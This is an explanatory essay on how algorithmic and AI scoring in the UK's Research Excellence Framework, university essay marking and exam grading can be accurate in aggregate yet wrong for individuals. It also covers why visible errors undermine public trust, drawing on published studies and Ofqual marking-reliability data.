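# Loss of trust in public assessment when an algorithm's score is visibly wrong

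## Public assessment exercises and the scores that algorithms give

Public bodies have used statistical models, and have considered using AI, to give the grades and scores that examiners, teachers or expert reviewers would otherwise give. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) tested whether software could predict the scores that experts give to journal articles in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic expert review of university research. In *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, a report to the UK's four higher education funding bodies, they listed a possible loss of credibility for the REF among the disadvantages of such software. Some people might lose trust in the system if they found AI predictions that were clearly wrong, even if the predictions were mostly correct (which the researchers called "a more subtle point"). By "the system" they seem to mean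 the REF as a whole and not just the software, since they use the word for the whole evaluation procedure elsewhere in the same list.

They raised the idea as a possibility, in two sentences. Their experiments measured how closely software could match experts' scores and did not test how people react to seeing a bad one. Funders still take the concern seriously. *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* (Salmon, 2026) reported remarks by Catriona Firth of Research England, the funding body that manages the REF. Firth ruled out any radically different method until the funders had tested it and found it "not just robust, but also widely perceived to be robust". She thought the perceptions of policymakers and researchers could well become a bigger obstacle to using more AI in the exercise than the newest models' ability to evaluate research, which was improving rapidly.

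### What depends on the scores

An assessment exercise is an official process that scores or grades many people, works or institutions under common rules. Grades in school-leaving exams help decide which university places and jobs are open to teenagers. Research assessment affects universities' public funding and their reputations with students and researchers. Teacher evaluations can affect decisions about pay, tenure and dismissal, and some US school districts have included a statistical estimate of pupils' progress in them.

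An algorithmic score is one produced by a statistical model, a machine-learning system or a language model. One argument for using such scores in an official exercise is that everyone gets the same treatment. Thelwall and colleagues pointed out that their software would always give the same article the same score within a subject, whichever university submitted it, which human reviewers do not always do. But uniformity also gives outsiders a reason to generalise from a single mistake. An algorithm that misjudges one essay has probably misjudged similar essays in the same way, whereas when one examiner misjudges an essay, the other examiners may still have done well.

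### How the Research Excellence Framework works

The REF first ran in 2014, replacing the older Research Assessment Exercise, and ran again in 2021. Universities must submit their material for the next round by November 2028, and the results will come out in December 2029. Each university makes a submission in every subject area where it is active, out of 34 areas called units of assessment (UoAs). A submission contains research outputs, case studies of what the research has done outside academia, and a description of the research environment. Outputs can be books, software or performances, but about 82 per cent are journal articles. According to REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results*, 157 institutions made 1,878 submissions in that round, containing 185,594 outputs.

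A sub-panel of experts for each UoA rates every output for originality, significance and rigour, on a scale from four stars down to "unclassified". Four stars mean world-leading quality, three mean internationally excellent work that falls short of the highest standards, two mean internationally recognised work, and one means nationally recognised work. Four main panels oversee the sub-panels, calibrate standards between subjects and sign off the outcomes, as the REF team explains in REF 2029's *Main panel responsibilities*. All this takes over a thousand experts about a year, and the funding bodies asked about AI mainly because they hoped to save some of that time.

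The REF team publishes the results as profiles. A profile gives the percentage of a submission that reached each star level, and universities often boil it down further to a grade point average. In an example from Birmingham City University's *How to interpret our results*, a department's outputs are 26 per cent four-star, 52 per cent three-star, 17 per cent two-star, 4 per cent one-star and 1 per cent unclassified, which gives

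4 × 0.26 + 3 × 0.52 + 2 × 0.17 + 1 × 0.04 = 2.98.

The funders have warned against turning such averages into league tables, but Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) observed in *Can artificial intelligence assess the quality of academic journal articles* that all institutions seem to do so anyway.

The results inform the allocation of around £2 billion a year. To estimate how their predictions would affect funding, Thelwall and colleagues valued a three-star article at a quarter of a four-star one, and anything below three stars at nothing. With these weights, marking a four-star article down to three stars removes three quarters of its value, while confusing one star with two doesn't change the university's funding. Outputs made up 60 per cent of the overall result in 2021 and will make up 55 per cent in 2029.

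Only the panel members for the UoA and the REF team know the score of an individual article. The REF team withholds even the profile for outputs when a university submitted three people or fewer, presumably because individual scores would be easy to guess in so small a group. Under REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), the funding bodies will publish a list of submitted outputs, without sorting it by author or showing the panels' decisions. The head of each institution will receive short, confidential written feedback on each of its submissions. There is no right of appeal, and the funding bodies maintain that this does not make the assessment any less robust. They also commit in the guidance to transparency to "reinforce the credibility" of the exercise, but they mean transparency about criteria, procedures and overall profiles. Thelwall and colleagues supposed that full openness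 was impractical because universities might challenge scores they thought unfair, and because published scores could harm researchers' privacy and mental health.

AI is not currently used to decide any of these scores. For the 2029 round, the REF team has barred panellists from uploading submitted material to AI tools and from using AI to judge quality. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, described the approach as cautious, with AI limited to internal administrative work. Algorithmic scoring in the REF therefore remains a proposal for some later round. In Times Higher Education's *REF 'not the place' to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), Firth argued that the REF was no place for experiments because so much money was at stake. Other speakers at the conference where she spoke doubted that the ban would be easy to sustain.

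### What makes a score wrong

Calling an algorithm's score wrong requires a reference judgement to compare it with, such as an expert's mark or a teacher's grade. Thelwall and colleagues used the provisional scores that sub-panels had given to 148,977 journal articles in the 2021 round as their reference judgements.

Individual accuracy is the share of single scores that match the reference judgement. Aggregate accuracy is how closely totals or averages for a school, a department or the nation match those that the reference judgements would give. Suppose a department submits ten articles, and the panel gives four stars to five of them and three stars to the other five. An algorithm also gives four stars to five articles and three stars to the rest, but only three of its four-star articles are among the panel's five. Four of the ten scores are wrong, so individual accuracy is 60 per cent,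 but the department's profile is the same as the panel's. Human reviewers can also do this deliberately. In focus groups that Thelwall and colleagues held with 2021 panel members, one participant explained that a panel facing a batch of borderline articles from one university might round some up and others down at random so that the overall profile came out right.

That practice is a reminder that reference judgements are imperfect. Some articles came to the same sub-panel more than once because co-authors at different universities had each submitted them. From these cases, Thelwall and colleagues roughly estimated that separate evaluations agree 86 per cent of the time. When two different units of assessment evaluated the same article, the figure was about 54 per cent. They defined an error as a departure from the correct score, but conceded that nobody knows how accurate the 2021 scores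 were. Where software and panel disagree, the software may have introduced a bias or corrected one. Participants in the focus groups thought it unlikely that the software would correct much bias, because panel members had received so much anti-bias training. The accuracy figures for the software ranged from no better than guessing in some subjects to 85 per cent for a selected group of articles, but strictly speaking they measure agreement with the panels' scores.

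A visible error is an individual score that people outside the scoring body can see and widely believe to be wrong. An algorithm can make thousands of errors that never become visible because nobody publishes the individual scores. A score can also be a visible error when it matches the reference judgement. If a celebrated paper was publicly known to have received two stars, most academics would consider the score a mistake, even if a human panel had also given it two.

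People call a score wrong for different reasons. In the most common case in the research literature, the software works as designed, on correct data, but predicts the wrong score because it has too little evidence. The software of Thelwall and colleagues used about 1,000 features, including citations, the journal, the authors' track record and words in the title and abstract. Panel members in the focus groups identified two kinds of article it would undervalue, excellent papers in little-known journals that happen to reach the right readers and papers whose focus is legitimately national. They also mentioned review articles. A genuine systematic review can earn between one and four stars and an ordinary review earns none, but telling them apart takes a close reading of the full text. Better models will make fewer of these errors, but they will still make some as long as their evidence is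 incomplete.

A processing fault occurs when a score differs from what the procedure should have given, for example because somebody attached one article's citations to another or loaded last year's file. The REF team already looks for faults in the material that universities send. In 2021 it checked samples of staff, outputs and impact case studies, among other things, and had submissions amended where necessary. A fault has a definite cause, so once staff find that cause they can fix it and run the calculation again. Until then, the fault may affect many scores at once.

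In other disputes, the score follows the rule correctly, but people reject the rule itself. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency, has signed a declaration against using journal-based measures as a stand-in for the quality of individual articles. A researcher whose paper lost a star because of the journal it appeared in could fairly object, even if a panel would have given the same score after reading the paper. Some focus group participants said that scoring an article without analysing its content goes against the spirit of research evaluation. Greater accuracy does not answer this kind of objection and can even provoke it. Thelwall and colleagues suggested using less AI for small submissions, where a few errors can move a department several places in a league table. This would have made the results more reliable, but panel members firmly opposed it because it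 would treat submissions unequally.

The 2022 report's warning about credibility concerns inaccurate predictions. But a student or author with a bad score often cannot tell whether the model predicted wrongly, a file was corrupt, or the rule worked as written. Public arguments tend to confuse these causes, as they did over the UK's exam grades in 2020.

### Trust, acceptance and how to measure them

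"Credibility" covers several attitudes that can change independently. Trusting a tool means expecting a particular algorithm to score work well. Institutional trust is a willingness to rely on the body that runs the exercise and to accept its results, whatever tools it uses. Accepting a result is narrower than either. It means treating a given grade or profile as settled and acting on it, which people often do without much trust. For example, a university that thinks its REF profile is unjust will still take the grant that comes with it.

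In focus groups, Thelwall and colleagues told panel members that a university's total score in a subject could stay almost the same when software replaced some of the human scoring. An overwhelming majority were still not happy with the AI. When the researchers instead offered the predictions as information to help panels with difficult cases, the panel members who saw that proposal were mostly happy with it. Both proposals used the same software but differed in whether people made the final decision, so the responses are evidence about which uses of the tool panel members found acceptable. They do not show whether anyone would have thought worse of Research England for adopting it.

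Surveys and protests provide different kinds of evidence about public trust. A survey answer records what someone is willing to say about an attitude at one moment, in reply to one wording. Answering takes almost no effort, and the respondent may have no stake in the exercise, but a well-drawn sample includes people who are indifferent or satisfied. Protesting takes more effort, so a protest is better evidence of strong feeling among those who turn up, but poor evidence about everyone else. Protesters may just as easily be objecting to a minister or a rule as to an algorithm, and the size of a protest depends partly on how quickly people can organise.

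People who appeal claim that one particular result is wrong, and they expect to gain from a correction. They do not necessarily distrust the institution. A student who appeals relies on the exam authority, or on a body that reviews its decisions, to put the matter right, and may well trust it more than a classmate who sees no point in trying. The number of appeals also depends on fees, deadlines and permitted grounds, so it can rise because the procedure has become easier or fall because people have given up on appealing. The REF will have no appeals, whatever universities think of their results.

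## How scores can be right in total and wrong for individuals

In the invented department of ten articles, the algorithm's four mistakes cancelled out by luck, so the department got the right profile. A department with hundreds of articles depends much less on luck. An algorithm can misjudge more than a quarter of the department's articles and still get their average score almost exactly right, provided that the mistakes are independent and raise scores as often as they lower them.

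### Why random errors cancel

Suppose that an algorithm gives 72 per cent of papers the correct number of stars. It scores 14 per cent of papers one star too high and 14 per cent one star too low. The average error is zero, because the two kinds of mistake balance. The standard deviation, which measures how far single errors typically lie from that average, is

√(0.14 × 1² + 0.14 × 1²) = √0.28 ≈ 0.53 stars.

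To get the error of a department's average, add up the errors on its papers and divide by the number of papers, n. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of n, because highs and lows partly offset each other. Dividing by n then gives the typical error of the average:

0.53 / √n.

The typical error in a department's average score is about 0.17 stars for 10 papers and about 0.03 for 400. The larger department's average is therefore far more reliable, even though about 112 of its papers have wrong scores, compared with about three in the smaller department.

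Systematic bias does not shrink in this way. Suppose the algorithm scores 20 per cent of papers too high and 8 per cent too low. Individual accuracy is still 72 per cent, but the average is now 0.12 stars too high, whether the department has 10 papers or 400. Random error would hide a bias of that size in the small department, but in the large one the bias is more than four times the random error. If every department had the same bias, their order would stay the same, but it can change if the algorithm favours some departments over others.

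Errors can also fail to cancel when similar papers share them, even if scores are too high as often as too low. Colleagues in a department tend to publish in the same journals and use the same methods, so an algorithm that undervalues one of their papers may well undervalue others. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the errors on any two papers would raise the typical error in the average score of 400 papers from 0.03 to 0.12 stars, and adding more papers would barely reduce it.

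The four-star maximum also creates a bias, because any error in scoring a four-star paper must lower its score. If the algorithm marked down to three stars 28 per cent of the papers in a department with only four-star papers, the department's average would fall by 0.28 stars. With a three-star paper worth a quarter of a four-star one, the department would lose 21 per cent of the value of its papers.

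### The REF 2021 experiments

The 72 per cent figure is the best result Thelwall and colleagues achieved for any subject when they tried to predict the REF's provisional scores in 2022. Their software used conventional machine learning from before ChatGPT, so it is now outdated as a scoring tool. But nobody can repeat the experiments with a newer model, because the individual scores no longer exist.

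In *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) started with 148,977 scores, excluding those from their own university, Wolverhampton. For the main tests, they cut these to 84,966 articles. They dropped articles they could not find in Scopus, a database of academic publications, those with very short abstracts, and those from 2019 and 2020, which had had little time to collect citations. They combined one-star and two-star articles, since neither earns any funding, which left three possible scores for the software to predict.

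The researchers tested how much the software's roughly 1,000 inputs helped by comparing three sets of them. The smallest set had nine inputs, mostly about citations and authors. The second added the journal's citation rate, and the third added 990 text features, including words, short phrases and journal names. Accuracy usually rose slightly with each addition, but in chemistry the nine basic inputs worked best.

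The researchers then tried 32 machine-learning methods. In each trial, the software learned from the panels' scores for 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the articles in a subject, and the researchers checked its predictions for the rest. They repeated every trial ten times with different random splits. Training on half the articles worked best, with accuracy of 65 to 72 per cent in eight subjects: clinical medicine, public health, agriculture, earth sciences, chemistry, physics, mathematics and economics. Chemistry and economics reached 72 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that these figures may be slightly too high because they picked the best of many methods after seeing the results.

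Part of this accuracy required no skill at all. Always guessing the commonest score in a subject would have been right 42 to 59 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also calculated accuracy above this baseline:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Chemistry had the highest value, 0.42, which means the software avoided 42 per cent of the mistakes that simple guessing would have made. In the arts and humanities it avoided hardly any.

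The text features were less informative about content than their number suggests. The word "we" appeared in over 72 per cent of four-star articles and under 44 per cent of those with one or two stars, and the researchers thought the software mainly used such wording to recognise the style of prestigious journals. Terms from qualitative research were associated with lower scores in some subjects. An algorithm that relies on such clues will repeat its mistakes across similar articles, so its errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

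To find out what was going wrong, the researchers looked at 500 articles on which the software had confidently disagreed with the panel. They lacked the subject knowledge to explain most of these disagreements. Panels had given only three stars to some large, well-cited studies of life-threatening conditions in prestigious journals. The panels may have spotted flaws that the journals' reviewers missed, or found the results routine. Someone who saw both scores without knowing which was which might easily have thought the panel's score was the mistake.

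### Why totals flatter the software

The predictions looked much better when added up for each institution. The table uses figures from Thelwall and colleagues to show the correlation between predicted and actual scores in five subjects (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Institutional scores are weighted by funding value.

| Unit of assessment | Single articles | Institutions' averages | Institutions' totals |
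|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.562 | 0.895 | 0.998 |
| Public Health | 0.507 | 0.906 | 0.995 |
| Chemistry | 0.505 | 0.897 | 0.978 |
| Mathematical Sciences | 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.984 |
| Computer Science | 0.382 | 0.724 | 0.945 |

Across the 12 most promising subjects, the correlations ranged from 0.664 to 0.906 for averages and from 0.945 to 0.998 for totals. The correlations for averages are higher than those for single articles because random errors cancel. The correlations for totals are higher still because an institution's total depends heavily on how many articles it submits, and everyone knows that number before the software scores anything.

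If three departments have 10, 100 and 400 articles with correct averages of 3.3, 2.8 and 3.1 stars, their correct totals are 33, 280 and 1,240 stars. An algorithm that gives every article three stars produces totals of 30, 300 and 1,200, which correlate with the correct totals at more than 0.999. Yet it gives all three departments the same average, so its scores can't show which is better. Funding does depend on totals, but these totals reflect only the number of articles, which can be counted without machine learning.

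Even when the correlation is high, the scores of particular institutions can change greatly. The researchers calculated what would happen if panels scored about 69 per cent of the journal articles and the software scored the rest. In most subjects, some small submissions gained or lost 25 per cent of the funding value of the articles that the software scored, or about 8 per cent of the value of all their articles. For submissions with more than 250 articles, the shifts reached 6 per cent, or 2 per cent overall. But the score of even the largest computer science submission moved by between 8 and 21 per cent on the predicted articles, depending on which random set of articles the software had learned from. Almost every institution changed rank at least once in ten runs. The researchers called these shifts "much too large to be acceptable".

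They also simulated saving the same labour without AI, by having panels score a random half of a large institution's articles and assume that the other half was just as good. This method has no built-in bias, but an institution's funding could realistically go up or down by 4 per cent by chance. The software did better than random sampling in clinical medicine, but random sampling would have been preferable in subjects where the software's predictions were weaker.

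In most of the eight best-predicted subjects, the software's errors also tended to help submissions with lower panel scores and hurt those with higher ones, with correlations between −0.5 and −0.85. The researchers attributed this to the limits of the scale, since a strong department has many four-star articles and any error on those lowers their score. They found no systematic advantage in these subjects for male or female first authors, or for early-career or experienced researchers. An algorithm can therefore pass some of the usual fairness tests and still shift money from stronger departments to weaker ones.

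### Leaving the harder papers to people

To make fewer mistakes, the researchers tried letting the software score only the articles it was likely to get right. Each prediction came with the software's estimate of the probability that it was correct. The researchers kept the predictions with the highest probabilities and left the remaining articles to the panels. With a target of 85 per cent accuracy, the software could score 2,879 articles. This fell to 1,385 at 90 per cent and 582 at 95 per cent.

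Prediction probabilities are high when an article's outward signs all agree. A highly cited trial in a leading journal by a large, successful international team might get a confident prediction of four stars, and a new author's uncited solo article in an obscure journal might get an equally confident prediction of one or two. The probabilities are therefore useful for most articles but unhelpful for an excellent one that looks weak by every outward sign. They were fairly reliable in the larger, better-predicted subjects and too optimistic in small ones.

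The researchers got further with active learning, in which the software helps to choose what people score next:

1. Panel members score a random 10 per cent of the articles, and the software learns from these scores.
2. The software predicts the remaining scores and picks out the 10 per cent of articles with the lowest prediction probabilities.
3. Panel members score those articles, and the software learns again from the larger set.
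4. The cycle repeats until predictions for the remaining articles reach the target accuracy. If they never do, people score everything.

Seven subjects reached 85 per cent. Panels still had to score 70 per cent of the eligible articles in chemistry, 80 per cent in clinical medicine and 90 per cent in the other five. That left 3,688 articles for the software, about 2.5 per cent of the journal articles in the exercise.

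At exactly 85 per cent accuracy, about 550 of those 3,688 scores would be wrong. The actual accuracy in the seven subjects was between 85.1 and 87.6 per cent, so the number would be about 495. Clinical medicine alone would have about 180 wrong scores, yet its overall accuracy would be 98.4 per cent, because that figure includes all the articles that people scored and treats those scores as correct. An official could truthfully publish that percentage, and about 180 sets of authors would still have good reason to complain.

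Active learning also reduced the shifts between institutions. Among the five largest submissions in each subject, the worst overall shift in any run was 2.6 per cent. But one chemistry submission shifted by 14 per cent overall in its worst run, and by 75 per cent on the articles the software scored. A shift of exactly 75 per cent appeared in several subjects, presumably because a small submission had only one predicted article and the software confused three stars with four.

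The researchers recommended against using any of these predictions to decide scores yet and proposed a pilot alongside the next REF. Focus group participants preferred showing the predictions to panels as extra information, but this would save no time.

### How 85 per cent compares with human agreement

Thelwall and colleagues chose 85 per cent as a rough equivalent of human accuracy because it was close to their 86 per cent estimate of agreement between experts. But that estimate is a guess based on little evidence. Among duplicate submissions to the same UoA, the scores matched 98.9 per cent of the time. The researchers did not believe that experts naturally agree so often, and suspected that many panels had compared the duplicates or copied one score to the others. They therefore used archaeology, which had the most duplicates of the subjects that did not seem to have checked systematically.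 Its scores agreed 86.4 per cent of the time, but it had only 44 such articles. Even if these were 44 independent comparisons, the estimate would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

The figures also cover different kinds of article. The software reached 85 per cent only after passing the hardest cases to people, whereas nobody had picked the archaeology articles for being easy to score. Experts might agree on far more than 86 per cent of the articles that were easy for the software. Some panel members thought a specialist could score these quickly anyway. Archaeology was also not one of the seven subjects where the software reached its target, and the software's predictions there correlated only weakly with the panel's scores.

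A fairer comparison would use the software's accuracy before it set aside the difficult articles. That accuracy was 72 per cent at best, which the researchers put 14 percentage points below human agreement. This comparison still mixes subjects and depends on the same 44 articles.

### Scoring by language models

In October 2022, the same researchers thought an AI system might need to know a field as well as a scientist does to judge its research well, and called this a distant goal. ChatGPT came out the following month. Researchers soon began to give language models the REF's published criteria and ask them to score articles, usually from just the title and abstract. This method needs no training on panel scores, so it can be used in subjects that had too few articles to train the earlier software.

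Thelwall (2025, *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*) obtained ChatGPT scores for 107,212 articles from REF 2021. The panels' scores for individual articles were no longer available, so he compared each article's ChatGPT score with the average for all the journal articles from the same department. The overall correlation was 0.42, against 0.223 for an indicator based on early citations, and it was positive in 33 of the 34 UoAs. Every article in a department has the same reference score, so even a perfect scorer could not reach 1, and the test cannot show how many individual articles the model scored correctly. It does show that the scores contain information about quality in nearly all subjects, which the 2022 software's scores did not.

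*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites tests in which ChatGPT could rarely name an article's department, or even its journal, from the title and abstract. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT did well because it had seen the published departmental results.

Thelwall submitted each article five times and averaged the scores, because ChatGPT often gives different answers to the same request. The arithmetic is the same as for a department. If the runs vary independently, averaging five of them cuts the variation to about 45 per cent of its original size, but it does not reduce an error that the model makes in every run.

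Language models' scores are poor when taken at face value. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) compared three models' scores with the internal ratings of 58 articles at the University of Sheffield's Information School and found a moderate correlation. But language models tend to give higher scores than people and to bunch them together, so the researchers consider a single score such as 3.05 almost useless until someone works out where it ranks among the model's other scores. They describe the scores as guesses, since the models do about as well with a title and abstract as with the full article. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about funding applications, calling the scores "essentially mostly wrong" but the rankings often useful.

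The overall level and spread of a model's scores are easy to correct. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to convert scores to the human scale by subtracting one number and multiplying by another. This can make the average and distribution match those of human experts, but it doesn't change the order of the applications, so a weak proposal that the model ranked above a strong one stays above it.

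In conference reviewing, a model's average score can be close to the human average even when its scores for individual papers are poor. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, studied 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and tried ten sets of instructions on one model. When they supplied past scores for reference and told the model to mark lower, its average came within 0.052 points of the human average. But the rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, was only 0.321, a weakness that checking only the averages would have missed.

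Human experts also disagree about which work is best, which limits how well any model can match them. In the grant study, the average correlation between reviewers was 0.242, and between panellists, who scored a narrower set of strong proposals, it was 0.381. A model that correlates only modestly with experts may therefore match them nearly as well as another expert would, but that correlation is still weak evidence that a particular applicant got the right score.

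Some of the models' errors are systematic. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells and lower scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research. GPT-OSS-120B's pattern could reflect real differences in quality, but the models disagree about how topics compare, so at least one must be biased. A department that specialises in an undervalued topic would consistently lose out, and neither submitting more papers nor having the model score each one repeatedly would correct the bias.

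### Marks pulled towards the middle

The same difficulties appear when language models mark students' work. In May 2026, OpRaise, a project led by psychologists and AI researchers at Cambridge, published *AI in University Assessment*, which tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays. The essays were volunteered by 125 students at three English universities, who had written them for formal assessments between 2022 and 2025. The test compared the models' marks with the official marks out of 100, after the universities' usual moderation.

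To give the models a good chance to succeed, the researchers tried 27 sets of instructions, varying how much of the marking criteria they supplied, what they told the model about the usual spread of marks, and how they asked it to reach a decision. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best instructions for each model. Then they combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate ones, and compared the combined marks with the official ones.

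| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

At Cambridge, the AI's marks agreed with human marks about as closely as two human markers would be expected to agree with each other. Agreement was lower at the other universities. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect this was because the range of grades differed. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where all the essays came from invigilated exams, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were all coursework. A narrow range would raise agreement if the models mostly gave middling marks, because those marks are right more often when most of the essays are middling.

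The models mostly gave middling marks. On average, every model marked essays with an official 75 several points too low and essays with an official 50 several points too high. AI and human marks agreed on average for essays with official marks somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. OpRaise also measured how much of the spread in human marks each model preserved, with 1 meaning all of it. The results ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

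In a simplified model of this effect, the algorithm agrees with human markers at 60 and shrinks every distance from 60 by 40 per cent. An essay worth 75 gets 69, which turns a first-class mark into an upper second. An essay worth 50 gets 54, and one worth 35, a fail, gets 45 and passes. If the class average is 60, it doesn't change, so checking the average would not reveal these errors, which are largest for the best and worst students. Stretching the marks back out would restore the spread, but it would also magnify any random errors in them.

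Combining the models did not remove the pull towards the middle, because all three had it. They agreed with each other more than with the human markers. At least two of them gave the same degree class for over 99 per cent of essays, though all three agreed for only 56 per cent. Each was also highly consistent when re-marking 100 essays over five days: Gemini gave identical marks 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and GPT 84 per cent. A university that tested only for consistency would have missed the problem, because a model can give an excellent essay too low a mark every time.

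The models also gave somewhat higher marks to longer essays and to those with more complex sentences or a wider vocabulary, although these features had almost no relationship with the human marks. The effects were small, but averaging over more essays or models may not remove them, and they could disadvantage a student who writes plainly. OpRaise concluded that the models were not yet good enough and recommended that any university considering AI marking test it on its own assessments first. The researchers note that the results apply only to the versions tested.

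In a separate study, Smith, Shore and Francis, with other colleagues, found a similar pattern in bioscience. They had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate essays against seven criteria, under four sets of instructions. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), ChatGPT tended to mark weak essays higher than human markers did and strong essays lower. Its overall marks were fairly close to the human ones on average, but for one essay the two marks were 40 points apart.

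## How a wrong score comes to be seen

In the bioscience study, the researchers could spot a 40-point gap because they had two marks for every essay. A student normally gets one mark and never learns what another marker would have given. Most wrong scores probably go unnoticed for this reason, whether a person or an algorithm gave them.

### What makes an error visible

Someone outside the scoring body has to learn the score of a particular person or paper, since a department's average doesn't show which articles the algorithm misjudged. Whoever learns it also needs another judgement to compare it with, such as last year's result, an expert's opinion or, for UK students in 2020, the grade their teachers had submitted. The gap has to be larger than ordinary disagreement would explain. A teacher who would have given an essay five points out of seven may accept a four but not a zero.

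The person then needs a way to bring the case to others' attention, such as an appeal, a lawsuit or a newspaper. In Texas, schools can ask the state to rescore tests, and San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that requests nearly tripled in a year.

People will only blame an algorithm for a wrong score if they know one was used. In Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, a state official estimated that an automated system alone had scored about 90 per cent of the essays in New Jersey's tests the year before. According to Julie Borst of Save Our Schools New Jersey, an advocacy group, many parents "have no idea this is a thing". Those parents would presumably blame an absurd score on a careless human marker.

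### Counting visible errors

A simple formula gives the number of visible errors to expect:

visible errors = scores issued × error rate × share of errors detected.

The share detected depends on all the conditions above. Suppose an exam authority sends every student an algorithmic score. Half of the students with wrong scores have a rival judgement, a fifth of those see a gap too large to explain away, and half of those make their case public. The share detected is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the authority issues 100,000 scores and 15 per cent are wrong, the public will hear about

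100,000 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 750 errors.

For a confidential exercise, take the 3,688 REF articles that the software of Thelwall and colleagues could score with about 85 per cent accuracy. If leaks exposed one error in a thousand, the expected number of visible errors would be

3,688 × 0.15 × 0.001 ≈ 0.55.

Even then, the chance of at least one visible error would be about 42 per cent if leaks were independent. If the REF published the scores and people detected 5 per cent of the errors, about 28 would be visible.

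The formula leaves out false alarms, where people think a correct score is wrong. In the exam example, 85,000 scores are correct. If 1 per cent of them looked wrong to the public, there would be 850 false alarms, more than the real errors that became known. A more accurate algorithm would not reduce these false alarms.

### Why fewer human errors come to light

Human markers also make many errors, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has measured how often their marks differ from those of senior colleagues. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, uses data from the summer 2017 exams, covering GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and the AS and A-levels that follow. Exam boards monitor examiners by giving them some answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about 5 per cent of their work. The examiners do not know which answers these are and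 cannot see the earlier marks.

Exam boards test examiners with answers that senior examiners have already marked. Ofqual calls the senior examiners' mark "definitive", and the candidate keeps that mark, so an examiner's mistake on a test answer doesn't affect the candidate. Other answers usually have no second mark that would reveal a mistake.

The researchers had 16.4 million pairs of marks from 453 exam papers. For each question, they calculated how far examiners' marks typically differed from the definitive mark. They then combined the questions, assuming that errors on different questions were independent, and compared the overall error with the width of the grades. Suppose a grade is 10 marks wide and marking errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 marks. A candidate whose definitive mark is in the middle of the grade has a 79 per cent chance of getting that grade,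 but a candidate one mark above the lower boundary has only a 59 per cent chance. The researchers averaged such probabilities over the marks candidates actually got.

The table shows the average probabilities for single papers implied by the figures of Rhead and colleagues.

| Subject | Probability of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---:|
| Mathematics | 0.875 |
| Chemistry | 0.861 |
| Physics | 0.805 |
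| French | 0.741 |
| Psychology | 0.640 |
| Economics | 0.580 |
| English literature | 0.510 |
| History | 0.509 |
| English language and literature | 0.446 |

Grades for whole qualifications are more reliable than grades for single papers because errors on different papers partly cancel. The probability of a candidate getting the definitive grade for a qualification ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. In every qualification, candidates had at least a 95 per cent chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it.

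Dennis Sherwood, a long-standing critic of Ofqual, takes these results to mean that one grade in four is wrong. In the Sixth Form Colleges Association's *Exam grades MUST be reliable and trustworthy*, he estimates that about 1.5 million grades are wrong each summer. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the higher education think tank HEPI, applies the same reasoning to students taking A-levels in English language, English literature and history, and estimates that only about 20 in every 100 would receive the right grade in all three. In September 2020, Ofqual's acting head, Glenys Stacey, told a parliamentary committee that grades "are reliable to one grade either way". Times Higher Education's *Exam results aren’t accurate enough to guarantee fair HE admissions* takes her remark to apply to every subject.

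In *How reliable are exam grades?*, Curnock Cook, who was a director at a former exam regulator, says that both the "one in four" figure and the "one grade either way" description are wrong. The dispute was still unresolved in June 2023, when a member of the House of Lords asked Ofqual's leaders whether that summer's grades would be reliable to one grade either way. Sherwood (2023) then wrote to Ofqual asking it to settle the matter.

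Much of the disagreement is about the word "wrong". Two examiners can give an essay different marks and both have good reasons, but the exam boards record only one definitive mark. Rhead and colleagues therefore describe their measure as stringent and expect that counting every legitimate mark would raise the probabilities. But some examiners may have remembered the test answers, which would make the marking look more consistent than it was. Sherwood's figure is a fair estimate of how often a senior examiner would have given a different grade, but it does not show that a quarter of grades are indefensible. A student can still be unlucky and miss a university place because they received the lower of two legitimate marks.

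Very few of these grades become known as errors. Sherwood (2022), in *HEPI Christmas Quiz*, counted 53,765 changed grades out of about 5.97 million for summer 2022, or 0.9 per cent. Jo Saxton, then Ofqual's chief regulator, had told MPs that the small number of changes after reviews was "a key piece of evidence that exam grades are right". But the 0.9 per cent is a share of all grades, including those nobody asked to have reviewed. If a quarter of grades were wrong, reviews corrected only about 3.6 per cent of the errors.

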